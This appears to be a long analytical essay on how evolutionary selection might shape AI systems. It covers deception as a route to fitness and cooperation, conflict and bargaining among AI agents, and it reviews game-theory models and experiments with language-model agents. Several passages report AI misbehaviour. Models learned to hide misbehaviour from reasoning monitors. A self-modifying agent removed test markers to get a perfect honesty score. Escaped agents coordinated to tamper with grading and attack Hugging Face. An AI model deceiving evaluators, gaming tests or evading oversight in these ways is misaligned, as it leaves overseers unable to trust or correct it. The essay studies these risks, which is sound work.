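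The Price equation holds for any trait in any population, so it doesn't determine whether selection favours selfishness. That depends on the sign of the covariance between selfishness and fitness, which depends on facts about AI systems and their users. Cowen in effect suggests that the covariance may be negative for ruthlessness, at least while people choose among the systems. A trait can also spread without causing the fitness advantage. If the fitter lineage in the example wins customers because it is cheaper to run, its tendency to overstate results will spread just as quickly.

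If the trait in the equation is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, which is never negative. Mean fitness therefore never falls if copying is faithful, a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example above, mean fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in one generation.

This guarantee fails when copying errors are frequent, and Harris describes a case from biology in which a less fit type wins. Fitness is represented as height in a landscape, and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. A narrow peak loses most of its offspring this way, while a broad hill keeps most of them. In a two-dimensional version of his model, a population on a peak about as wide as a typical mutation has a long-run growth rate of only 38 per cent of the peak's height, compared with 72 per cent for a hill three times as wide.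 The broad hill therefore wins even if it is only 60 per cent as high. Experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

### AI systems that design their successors

Harris thinks the biological model stops applying once AI systems design later AI systems. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, and a population that mutates back and forth among a limited set of types can settle into a steady mix. An AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, and it would have reasons for its design choices. The possible designs are also practically endless. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

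Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree that branches forever. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch leads to a successor it might design, with some probability. No lineage returns to an earlier program. People don't control these probabilities, which depend on what a program does when someone runs it, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants. He thus builds Cowen's first assumption into the model.

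In such a tree a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how well its line will do. Suppose people give program A twice the usual resources, but it designs successors that only ever hold their ground, with a fitness of 1.0. Program B gets half as much as A, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. B's descendants outnumber A's from the ninth generation, and their lead keeps growing. Harris measures this long-run success with what he calls a lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the total size of a program's line after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is the value that

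*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* grows, if it settles down at all. It amounts to taking the mean fitness of the descendants in each generation and then averaging those means geometrically over time. For A it is 1.0 and for B it is 1.1.

A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant will produce. Lines whose exponent has dropped below that of the original program may flourish for many generations, but their share of the population eventually shrinks towards zero. Selection here therefore favours skill at designing successors that are themselves good at designing successors. An evaluator who tests only how well a program works today could miss this skill.

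Fitness need not rise over time in this model. Harris's simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which each program designs only one possible successor and each successor is worse than the last. Selection has no variety to act on, so fitness can decline to zero. Harris notes that even a capable AI might design worse successors, because a temporary drop in fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

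To rule out a decline in fitness, Harris adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Once a program with a fitness of 1.5 has appeared, its locked copies multiply by 1.5 in every generation, and any line that grows more slowly in the long run becomes a vanishing share of the population. He proves that if fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit and nearly the whole population ends up close to it.

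Nearly the whole population also ends up as locked copies, so selection in this model favours exact self-copying. Seed values may still be lost, because the copies that take over preserve the design that came closest to the limit, and that design may have appeared long after the ones people started with.

Under a weaker condition, each program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on the long-run average, but mean fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely. Locking also guarantees less if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then be so successful that its descendants vastly outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those descendants may be useless. Mean fitness can keep reaching new highs while a large part of the population has a fitness of zero.

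High fitness is good for people only if it correlates with what they value. Harris shows that if the average benefit to people depends smoothly on fitness and is bounded, the expected benefit converges to the level the fittest programs provide, which could be high or low. The result does not cover cases where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because even a tiny and shrinking minority of such programs might cause one.

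### Capability and deception

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one that a program earns through real ability and one that it earns by misleading the people who evaluate it. He assumes that fitness is the sum of the two parts, that a program can have any amount of either, and that being deceptive doesn't affect how well a program designs capable successors. Given locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their highest possible levels.

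For example, suppose ability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 3. A fully capable and honest program gets 10 units, while an equally capable but fully deceptive one gets 13. The number of honest programs falls relative to the number of deceptive ones by 23 per cent each generation, and by 93 per cent over ten generations. The population ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible.

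This partly answers Cowen, because it happens in a world where people choose which programs reproduce, and choose the ones they think are best. When people pick the AI systems that please them, they select for pleasing people, and deception is one way to do that. The deception doesn't have to be deliberate. Hendrycks distinguishes levels of deception that run from fixed camouflage, through tricks an animal learns by trial and error, to lies that depend on knowing what someone else believes. A program that had only inherited a tendency to sound surer than it should would fit the model.

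The result depends on the assumption that deception has no downside. If evaluators in the example caught more than 3 in 13 deceptive programs (about 23 per cent) each generation and cut off all their computing power, the honest programs would spread instead. Catching that many isn't impossible, but the programs evaluators miss will tend to be the better deceivers. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and carried on with it.

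Harris tentatively concludes that AI systems should reproduce according to objective criteria, such as their scores on a well-defined computing task, rather than human judgement. If no person's opinion affects a program's fitness, the program gains no advantage by misleading anyone. He also thinks capping each program's fitness may help. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in an automatic test, and expects only the pressure to deceive human evaluators to disappear.

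In practice the two problems may be hard to separate. Lo and Zhao describe an agent produced by the self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent was tested for claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. No human judgement was involved, but anyone who read the score would have formed a false belief about the agent.

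The larger limitation, which Harris states himself, is that his AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code, respond to what others do or adjust to human behaviour. A program's fitness therefore never depends on which other programs exist, so none can exploit, threaten or help another. His results bear on how AI systems might come to treat their evaluators, but hardly at all on how they would treat one another.

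### How fast traits could spread

In the example with two lineages, the self-serving trait started at 50 per cent of the population. A new trait would normally start out much rarer, and Lo and Zhao calculate how much this matters under the three kinds of evolution they compare. They use their model of two actions, in which the best lineage matches the environment's odds. They suppose that the environment changes permanently, so that an action that used to be right 40 per cent of the time is now right 60 per cent of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest are still adapted to the old conditions. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has made up 99 per cent of the growth it loses by being badly adapted.

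Under Darwinian evolution, the speed depends on the adapted lineage's advantage in logarithmic growth per generation, Δ, which is 0.081 here. Lamarckian evolution adds inherited learning, which closes a fraction λ of the badly adapted lineage's remaining gap each generation. Agent-directed evolution adds a search among *n* variants, each able to close up to a fraction ρ of the gap. Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.1, ρ to 0.5 and *n* to 1, and ran 200,000 simulations.

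| Type of evolution | Long-run rate at which the loss shrinks | Rate in the example | Generations to make up 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.82 | 6.2 |

*G* is the average gain from searching among variants, and it depends on *n* and ρ. Because it is always positive, agent-directed evolution always has a higher long-run rate than Lamarckian evolution. Lamarckian evolution in turn beats Darwinian evolution if

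λ > 1 − *e*^(−Δ)

which means that learning has to close the gap faster than the adapted lineage outgrows its rivals. In the example λ has to be above 0.078, so the condition only just holds. Lo and Zhao prove that when it holds, all three types keep this order, both in their long-run rates and in the expected time to reach any sufficiently strict target.

The Lamarckian rate is only about 30 per cent higher than the Darwinian one, yet the population adapts more than six times as fast, mostly because a population that learns doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to become common. With an advantage of 0.081, a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 needs about 114 generations to make up half the population.

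These figures are more useful as comparisons than as forecasts, since Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is an improvement, and real changes to software often make it worse. The comparison still affects the argument about selfishness. If AI systems can learn and pass on what they have learned, training that happens to reward a selfish trait could produce it in many lineages within a few generations, without the trait having to spread from one unscrupulous company's product. A helpful trait could spread in the same way. Learning also weakens selection between lineages, because the others catch up with the early leader, so what the training and tests reward matters more than who is competing with whom.

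Small mistakes in what the tests reward could last a very long time. If tests have pushed nearly everyone to 0.5 when the right frequency is 0.7, as in the earlier example, a lineage with the right behaviour that starts as one in 10,000 will catch up in about 110 generations. If the tests have pushed everyone to 0.69, it will need about 39,000 generations. An error that small barely slows growth, so selection takes a long time to remove it, but it might matter to people far more than its effect on growth suggests.

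### When selfishness pays

Brennan and colleagues use a similar model to study what happens when completing a task conflicts with following a rule. An office assistant, for instance, may have to decide whether to send a document to someone who may lack permission to see it. Each copy of the agent either completes the task or follows the rule, and only copies that do what the environment rewards in that generation leave successors.

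If a test scores only completed tasks, the fastest-growing lineage of AI systems always completes the task, whatever its designers intended. Suppose this lineage moves to a setting where, in each generation, people reward either completing the task (80 per cent of the time) or following a rule that conflicts with it (20 per cent). The lineage will die out the first time people reward following the rule, which takes five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage in the new setting has 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Where people never reward breaking the rule, selection favours never breaking it.

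The mixed lineage wins even though each of its copies makes the rewarded choice only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always does the task. Mixing is a hedge, and it helps only because every copy faces the same conditions in a given generation. If each copy faced its own separate chance of reward, the lineage would also do best by always doing the task. When the risk is half shared, the best proportion of copies doing the task is 88 per cent. How much rule-following survives in these doubtful situations therefore depends on whether people's reactions affect all the copies at once, as a new law or a public scandal might, or only one customer's copy at a time.

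Brennan and colleagues connect their result to OpenAI's escaped models, whose attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skill in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents were each given a task in an isolated environment and scored on completing it. They found a shared software registry, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, which is roughly what one would expect from agents that had adapted to scores alone. However, they also recorded refusals, restraint and cases where agents helped others for no benefit to themselves, and Brennan and colleagues point out that none of this shows how the agents acquired their behaviour.

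Their model also shows a problem with Harris's advice. Objective tests of ability would remove the incentive to charm human evaluators, but if they scored only completed tasks, they would also remove the incentive to behave well. Developers would need to write objective tests of conduct, which is much harder, or bring back human evaluators and accept some selection for systems that deceive them.

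Selection therefore favours selfishness only if selfish behaviour brings in more computing power than it loses through detection and punishment, and if successors inherit it faster than developers can train it out. Hendrycks has given reasons to think that competition will push the AI industry towards those conditions. But the modellers chose the numbers in these models for illustration, so the models cannot show whether selfish AI systems in actual use gain more computing power than helpful ones.

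## When does competition lead AI systems to cooperate?

Actual AI systems, unlike the programs in Harris's model, will be able to help or exploit one another, and selection could favour either behaviour. Which one it favours depends largely on whether the systems expect to meet again and what they can find out about each other.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two AI agents exchange data, and each can send the other good data or junk. If both send good data, each gains 3 units of computing power. If both send junk, each gains 1. If only one sends junk, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. An agent gains more by sending junk whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two agents that consider only their own gains will get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, where sending good data is cooperating and sending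 junk is defecting.

If agents meet only once, selection favours defectors. Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two agents will play another. One of them follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. If the other agent always cooperates, it can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

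If it defects from the start, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ, the probability of another round, is 0.5 or more. At 0.9, which means ten rounds on average, cooperating yields an expected total of 30 and defecting yields 14. At 0.3, cooperating yields 4.3 and defecting yields 5.4.

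A more forgiving strategy sustains cooperation only if the agents expect to interact for longer. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, so a partner can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation. This is unprofitable only if δ is at least two thirds. The agents must also not know which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

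Selection can spread grim trigger, but only if enough agents already use it. Take a large population in which a share *p* plays grim trigger and the rest always defect, with random meetings and δ at 0.9. Two grim-trigger agents earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and the other agent 9. Grim trigger does better on average when

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

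which holds if *p* is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Below that, grim-trigger agents meet each other too rarely and selection removes them, so populations with the same rules can end up in different places.

No strategy is best against every opponent. Always defecting is the best reply to an agent that always cooperates, but it does badly against grim trigger if δ is high. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a set of tests for language models, therefore measures each model's success relative to a population of others. In one game, the model Qwen3-30B came second of six in an evenly mixed population, but fifth once the more successful models had spread.

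### Relatives and reputations

Repeated meetings are not the only route to cooperation. Biologists explain much of the help that animals give their relatives by kin selection. If helping costs the giver *c* and brings the recipient *b*, selection favours it when

*rb* > *c*

where *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random individual to carry the same heritable trait. For exact copies of one program *r* is 1, so selection favours any help between them that brings more than it costs. Teams of copies may therefore cooperate very well without being any kinder to other lineages.

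Reputation can support cooperation between strangers. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a game in which one agent can pay *c* to give another *b*, and no two agents ever meet twice. Nobody can repay a favour, but agents can refuse to help those who have refused others. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can sustain cooperation if everyone can see how everyone else has behaved and if

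γ ≥ *c*/*b*

where γ is the weight agents give to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If help costs 1 and brings 4, a weight of one quarter is enough. Agents don't have to see everything themselves, since truthful gossip from the recipients of help will do. If only the two parties ever know what happened, or if everyone knows when the game will end, self-interested agents will always defect.

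Reputation is harder to use in groups, because an agent can't help the good members without also helping the bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that under all the stable rules that keep groups cooperating, agents help if every member has a good reputation and stop if even one does not. This makes cooperation fragile in large groups. If 5 per cent of agents have a bad reputation, about 81 per cent of random groups of four contain no such agent, compared with only 4 per cent of groups of 64. The paper also reports that current language models tend to judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation in the long run.

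### What happens when language models play

Researchers have begun to run selection experiments on agents built from language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the higher-scoring half survived and advised the new agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

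Selection may not have caused these changes, because new agents also wrote new strategies, and models may lean towards or away from cooperation whenever they write one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by adding a comparison group without selection. Its 20 agents did arithmetic for pay, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions. In the comparison group, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent over 25 rounds, although with ten runs this could have been luck. In a market that charged agents for the length of their output and ignored their mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The agents had no information about what the market rewarded.

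That experiment suggests a way for cooperation to disappear, though it didn't involve cooperation itself. The market selected for short answers, and accuracy fell because models need to write out their working to get long sums right. If agents also need to reason at length to work out whom to trust, selection for short answers could make them worse at cooperating even where cooperation would benefit them.

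Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He asked four recent models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turn them into code, then had the programs play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, in which higher-scoring agents were more likely to reproduce, until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive strategies won between 2 and 27 per cent of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the third expected by chance.

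This is encouraging, but matches of 1,000 rounds are about as favourable to cooperation as a test can be. Mistakes made a large difference. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed each agent's move 10 per cent of the time, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. This is because, at that rate, one of the two agents makes a mistake within about five rounds on average, and grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. When aggressive agents also made up two thirds of the starting population, they won 52 to 77 per cent of runs. They would have won 67 per cent by chance, so in most of these cases selection still worked slightly against them, but too weakly to offset their initial majority.

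Better strategic thinking could also help aggressors. When the four models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive strategies improved relative to the cooperative ones in every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive strategies' average payoff rose from about 60 to 91 per cent of the cooperative strategies' payoff. In runs without mistakes where they started with a two-thirds majority, they won 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

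A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), repeated the test with models from four Chinese companies and used a single outside model to turn all the strategies into code. With the standard prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive strategies won 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's model and 9 per cent for DeepSeek's. The Chinese models averaged 5 per cent, the same as the Western models, so the company mattered more than the country. Cooperative strategies won most often in only 6 of 12 combinations, and neutral strategies did in the other 6. The difference between these outcomes is small, because neutral strategies cooperated almost perfectly with cooperative ones.

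*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation. The study simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy, and let users copy others who had earned more. The assistants played in groups and knew only how many members had cooperated in the last round, not which ones. In a public goods game, each member could contribute one unit, which doubled in value and was shared among the whole group. The population ended up with 65 per cent of the possible welfare in groups of four, and 4 per cent in groups of 64. In a game about sharing a renewable resource, such as a forest, the figures were 91 and 15 per cent.

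The arithmetic of the public goods game explains part of the difference. A contributor gets back 2/*n* of each unit in a group of *n*, which is half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If half of all assistants are public-spirited, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them and do very well, which gives others a reason to copy them. With groups of 64 this practically never happens. In a large anonymous group, nobody can punish a defector without hurting everyone else, whereas a player in a two-person game can stop cooperating with a defector.

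Many real interactions between AI systems could resemble the large groups more than the long matches between pairs. Willis and colleagues give the example of web crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. The crawlers competed to download from small code-hosting sites and overloaded some of them, taking them offline.

Institutions can change the result. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, first in single games and then with extra rules. A mediator could choose moves for any players who delegated to it, or players could sign contracts that tied payments to their actions. The table gives welfare on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used the models' scores against each other to calculate what would happen if the more successful models became more common.

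| Rules added to the game | Even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23 to 32 | Not calculated |
| A mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The same selective pressure eliminated the little cooperation that occurred in single games and made cooperation nearly universal under rules that rewarded it. GPT-4o, the oldest model, did worst in both cases. In single games it often cooperated with models that defected, and under the other rules it still defected or chose at random when cooperating would have benefited it more.

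Reputation had surprisingly little effect in these tests, but it worked much better in those by Zhu and colleagues, whose agents could gossip by describing and criticising each other's behaviour in words. Their four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never cooperated without gossip but cooperated 69 to 100 per cent of the time with it. Replacing the gossip with a simple good-or-bad signal made several models cooperate less. The two studies used different games and models, so verbal gossip may not explain the whole difference in results.

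### Could competition produce values as well as cooperation?

Agents that cooperate because it benefits them may not have anything people would recognise as kindness or honesty. Alexander feared that competition would eventually eliminate everything that didn't help agents compete. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied, in a December 2025 talk in San Diego, that human values came from this kind of competition.

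His first example is plankton, which compete fiercely in water that offers few distinct niches, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. He gives several reasons. Extra investment in one ability usually brings diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. Each new species creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. And a species' advantage often shrinks as it becomes common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

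Frequency-dependent selection can also preserve aggression, however. In a classic model by John Maynard Smith and George Price, animals compete for food worth 4 units. "Hawks" always fight, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. "Doves" share with each other and give way to hawks. Two hawks therefore average −3 each, a hawk gets 4 from a dove, and two doves get 2 each. Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawks, with neither type taking over and aggression remaining permanently.

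Millidge's second argument is that competition favours the drives that hold human groups together, because a group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't. Friendship gives people allies when they are in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy keeps anyone from becoming too powerful. Cultures then turn these drives into ideals such as justice and duty, which they teach to children. Millidge thinks slack, or relief from competition, mostly leads to random drift, whereas Alexander had thought values needed some slack to survive.

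The first condition for cooperation, in Millidge's account, is roughly equal power, because a coalition can't restrain an agent that is stronger than all its members combined. AI systems may differ in power much more than humans do, but Millidge points out that an AI can be stronger than any other and still weaker than all the others together. The others could still restrain an AI with 30 per cent of the world's computing power by joining forces, but they might not be able to restrain one with 60 per cent.

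Agents must also have something to gain from each other. Humans want many different things, which makes trade easy. An AI that wanted only paper clips and another that wanted only staples would have fewer trades to make, although both would still lose if fighting destroyed resources.

Cooperation breaks down if agents can cheat undetected, but many human values exist because cheating is possible and people need reasons not to do it. If AI systems could read each other's thoughts well enough to make deception impossible, they might cooperate more than humans ever have, but honesty and loyalty would no longer have a function. Millidge isn't sure that this would be bad.

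AI systems would probably remember and communicate better than humans, since they can keep complete records and exchange information far faster than people can talk. They may also last indefinitely, which removes the problem of a known final round. However, a reputation is only useful if it stays attached to the agent that earned it, and a program that can restart under a new name can escape a bad reputation more easily than a dishonest person can.

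The last condition is limited computation, and Millidge worries that AI systems may be too capable to meet it. He sees rules such as "don't steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually turns out badly for the thief, and people can't work out every exception, so they learn not to steal at all. An AI that could calculate every case wouldn't need the shortcut. Playing against grim trigger, it would cooperate if there were a 90 per cent chance of another round. If the chance fell to 40 per cent, it would defect, while an agent that valued keeping its word would not. A society of such AIs could be peaceful and prosperous, and betrayal might never become worthwhile, but its members would be cooperating without valuing cooperation itself.

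Zhu and colleagues' results fit this worry fairly well. Reasoning models cooperated when gossip made it worthwhile and mostly stopped when it didn't, while some chat models, which answer without long deliberation, kept cooperating even when it lost them points. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, cooperated 36 per cent of the time without gossip. The researchers had told all the agents to pursue their own interests, so the results show how well the models calculate rather than what they would value without that instruction.

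One reader of the talk argued that it doesn't take great intelligence to abandon a shortcut. People constantly drop habits that no longer help them, as when someone replaces a calendar app. Friendship is different because a friend cares about the other person and not only about the benefits. On this view, competition might give AI systems plenty of cooperative habits, but these would disappear as soon as they stopped being useful.

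Other readers doubted that the values would resemble ours even if the conditions held. Evolution has produced cooperation in many ways. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers, which keeps the colony working for the queen's offspring without anything like a human sense of fairness. As one reader put it, another tool-using social species could have instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. AI systems didn't evolve as animals, but they learn from human writing, which gives them at least a detailed knowledge of human values. It's unclear whether that knowledge would turn into motives that last under competition.

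### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Millidge explains human sociability by arguing that groups which cooperate defeat those which don't. On this account, cooperation inside a group can make it more dangerous to everyone else. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether rivalry between groups makes language models more cooperative. They had small open models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals or in two teams of three. Agents built on the Phi4 model cooperated 21 per cent of the time when they played repeatedly without teams and 13 per cent when they played only against the other team. When they played with both teammates and rivals, they cooperated 43 per cent of the time, mostly with teammates. Agents built on Qwen3 showed a smaller increase, while those built on Cogito cooperated most when they faced only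 rivals.

The instructions probably account for some of this. In the condition with both teammates and rivals, Tonini and Galke told agents to maximize their team's score as well as their own. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate and at most 5 otherwise, so the instruction itself gave agents a reason to cooperate with teammates.

Language models may favour their own side even without such a reason. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. The agents gave more points to their own group, but this bias disappeared when they were told that the other group was human.

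It is unclear how long such consideration for humans would survive selection. Reciprocity protects those who can return favours or retaliate, and coalitions need members who add to their strength. Humans have cooperated with each other on an enormous scale while treating most other animals as they pleased. If people had little to offer AI systems or to threaten them with, the systems could develop trust, reputations and alliances that excluded people. One reader of Millidge's talk compared this to a world of corporations. Corporations can also keep agreements and build reputations, but their cooperation would benefit nobody if nothing else existed.

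### Why capable agents may still fight

Even agents that would all prefer a peaceful agreement may fail to reach one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but still came close to starting one. Making each AI system pursue its developers' goals, or making it a highly skilled negotiator, would not remove this danger.

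Suppose two AI systems want resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that value and leave the rest to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from war, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both. They could still end up fighting for several reasons.

Private information is one reason AI systems may fight instead of agreeing on a division. If each system believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. They could compare their evidence, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength and suspect the other of doing the same. The Center adds that agents start with different assumptions, which may come from accidents of training. One may regard its own threat as serious while the other thinks it is a bluff, and there may be no neutral way to tell which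 assumptions are reasonable.

Another cause is that agents may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a deal. Suppose one system will soon be strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time. Its rival could then expect only 16 from a war, and would have to accept almost any terms. If the rising system can't bind itself now to leave an equal division alone later, its rival may prefer to fight today for an expected 40. (AI systems may have ways to bind themselves that humans lack.)

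Too much commitment can be just as dangerous. An agent that refuses every unfair offer is harder to exploit, so both training and competition could favour such refusals. But if one system has committed to accepting no less than 55 and the other no less than 50, they will fight, even though either would have done better by accepting 45 than by fighting. Each also has an incentive to commit first and leave the other to give way.

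The systems may also use incompatible rules for deciding what is fair. One might want to divide the resources equally, and the other to put them where they would produce the most. Both rules are reasonable, so the talks could fail even if neither agent is selfish or mistaken. There is some evidence that humans learn different rules in different places. In one kind of experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

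AI systems that train together would probably learn compatible rules for bargaining, because failed negotiations would lower their scores. Systems from separate companies might meet for the first time when the stakes were already high. They could try to agree on a rule then, but each rule would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Selection might remove agents that fight too often if the fights were small and frequent, but it could do little about a single war that destroyed most of what they were competing for. The Center thinks today's developers may find it easier to agree on compatible rules than their future systems would, because the developers can't yet tell which rule would favour them.

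## How far can the behaviour of many interacting AI systems be predicted?

If AI systems meet repeatedly, keep records and sign enforceable contracts, we can reasonably expect a good deal of cooperation. But those conditions aren't enough to predict who will cooperate with whom, on what terms or for how long, for four reasons: repeated dealings have many possible equilibria, learning agents can keep changing their behaviour in response to one another, selection can produce strategies that no modeller included, and the agents may be more capable than the people forecasting them. Better data would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

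### Many equilibria

The folk theorem in game theory applies to players who are likely enough to keep meeting. Under the theorem, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more on average than that player could secure if the others were hostile. The players keep to the pattern because anyone who departs from it loses the others' cooperation afterwards, and that loss outweighs the gain from a single departure.

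The two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma exchange good data or junk, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. If both always send good data, each can expect a total of 30 units of computing power, and if both always send junk, each can expect 10. But they could also settle into a lopsided arrangement in which one agent always sends good data, the other sends junk in odd-numbered rounds and good data in even-numbered ones, and both switch permanently to junk if either breaks the pattern. The exploited agent can then expect about 14 units and its partner about 41. The exploited agent has no reason to leave, since refusing the arrangement from the start would bring it only 10.

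We therefore can't predict which arrangement two agents will reach just from what they want and how often they will meet. The outcome also depends on their history, just as the spread of grim trigger depended on how many agents already used it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the same dependence in populations with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat.

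This kind of uncertainty shrinks over time, because someone who watched the early rounds could often predict the later ones. But chance still matters. As long as nobody defects, agents that always cooperate earn exactly as much as agents that play tit-for-tat, so their relative numbers drift at random. If the unconditional cooperators become common enough, defectors can invade. An observer might know that cooperation could collapse in this way without knowing when.

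### Learning that never settles

Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices an opponent choosing rock too often will play more paper. The opponent then has reason to play more scissors, which makes rock attractive to the first player. Both are learning sensibly, but they may never settle because each keeps changing the strategy that the other has learned to beat.

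Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated this process with two players who had 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player gives every move a score, *Q*, and updates it after each step:

*Q*(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*Q*(*t*) + payoff

The payoff is what the move would earn against the opponent's current mix of moves, and α is the rate at which players forget the past. A player chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Experiments suggest that people learn games in roughly this way.

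When the players forgot quickly and one's gain was the other's loss, their strategies usually settled down. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme cases, a move was very likely for a while, and then its probability fell to as low as 10⁻⁷².

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow into large differences in the outcome, which limits how far more precise measurement can extend a forecast. If the error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

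Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more than two players. For games with unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues calculated that learning leads to a single stable equilibrium only if

α/β > √(*e*(*p* − 1))

where *p* is the number of players. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. For the same β, a hundred players would have to forget about ten times as fast as two players for their behaviour to settle. What happens below the threshold depends on the players' interests. If these conflict, the usual result is chaos. If they coincide, the players do settle, but into one of several equilibria that depends on where they started.

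AI systems that kept complete records would have long memories. Such records help agents build reputations, which makes cooperation easier, but in this model long memories also make behaviour harder to predict. Even after a long period of chaotic behaviour, an observer might be wrong to expect it to continue, since some of the simulated games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

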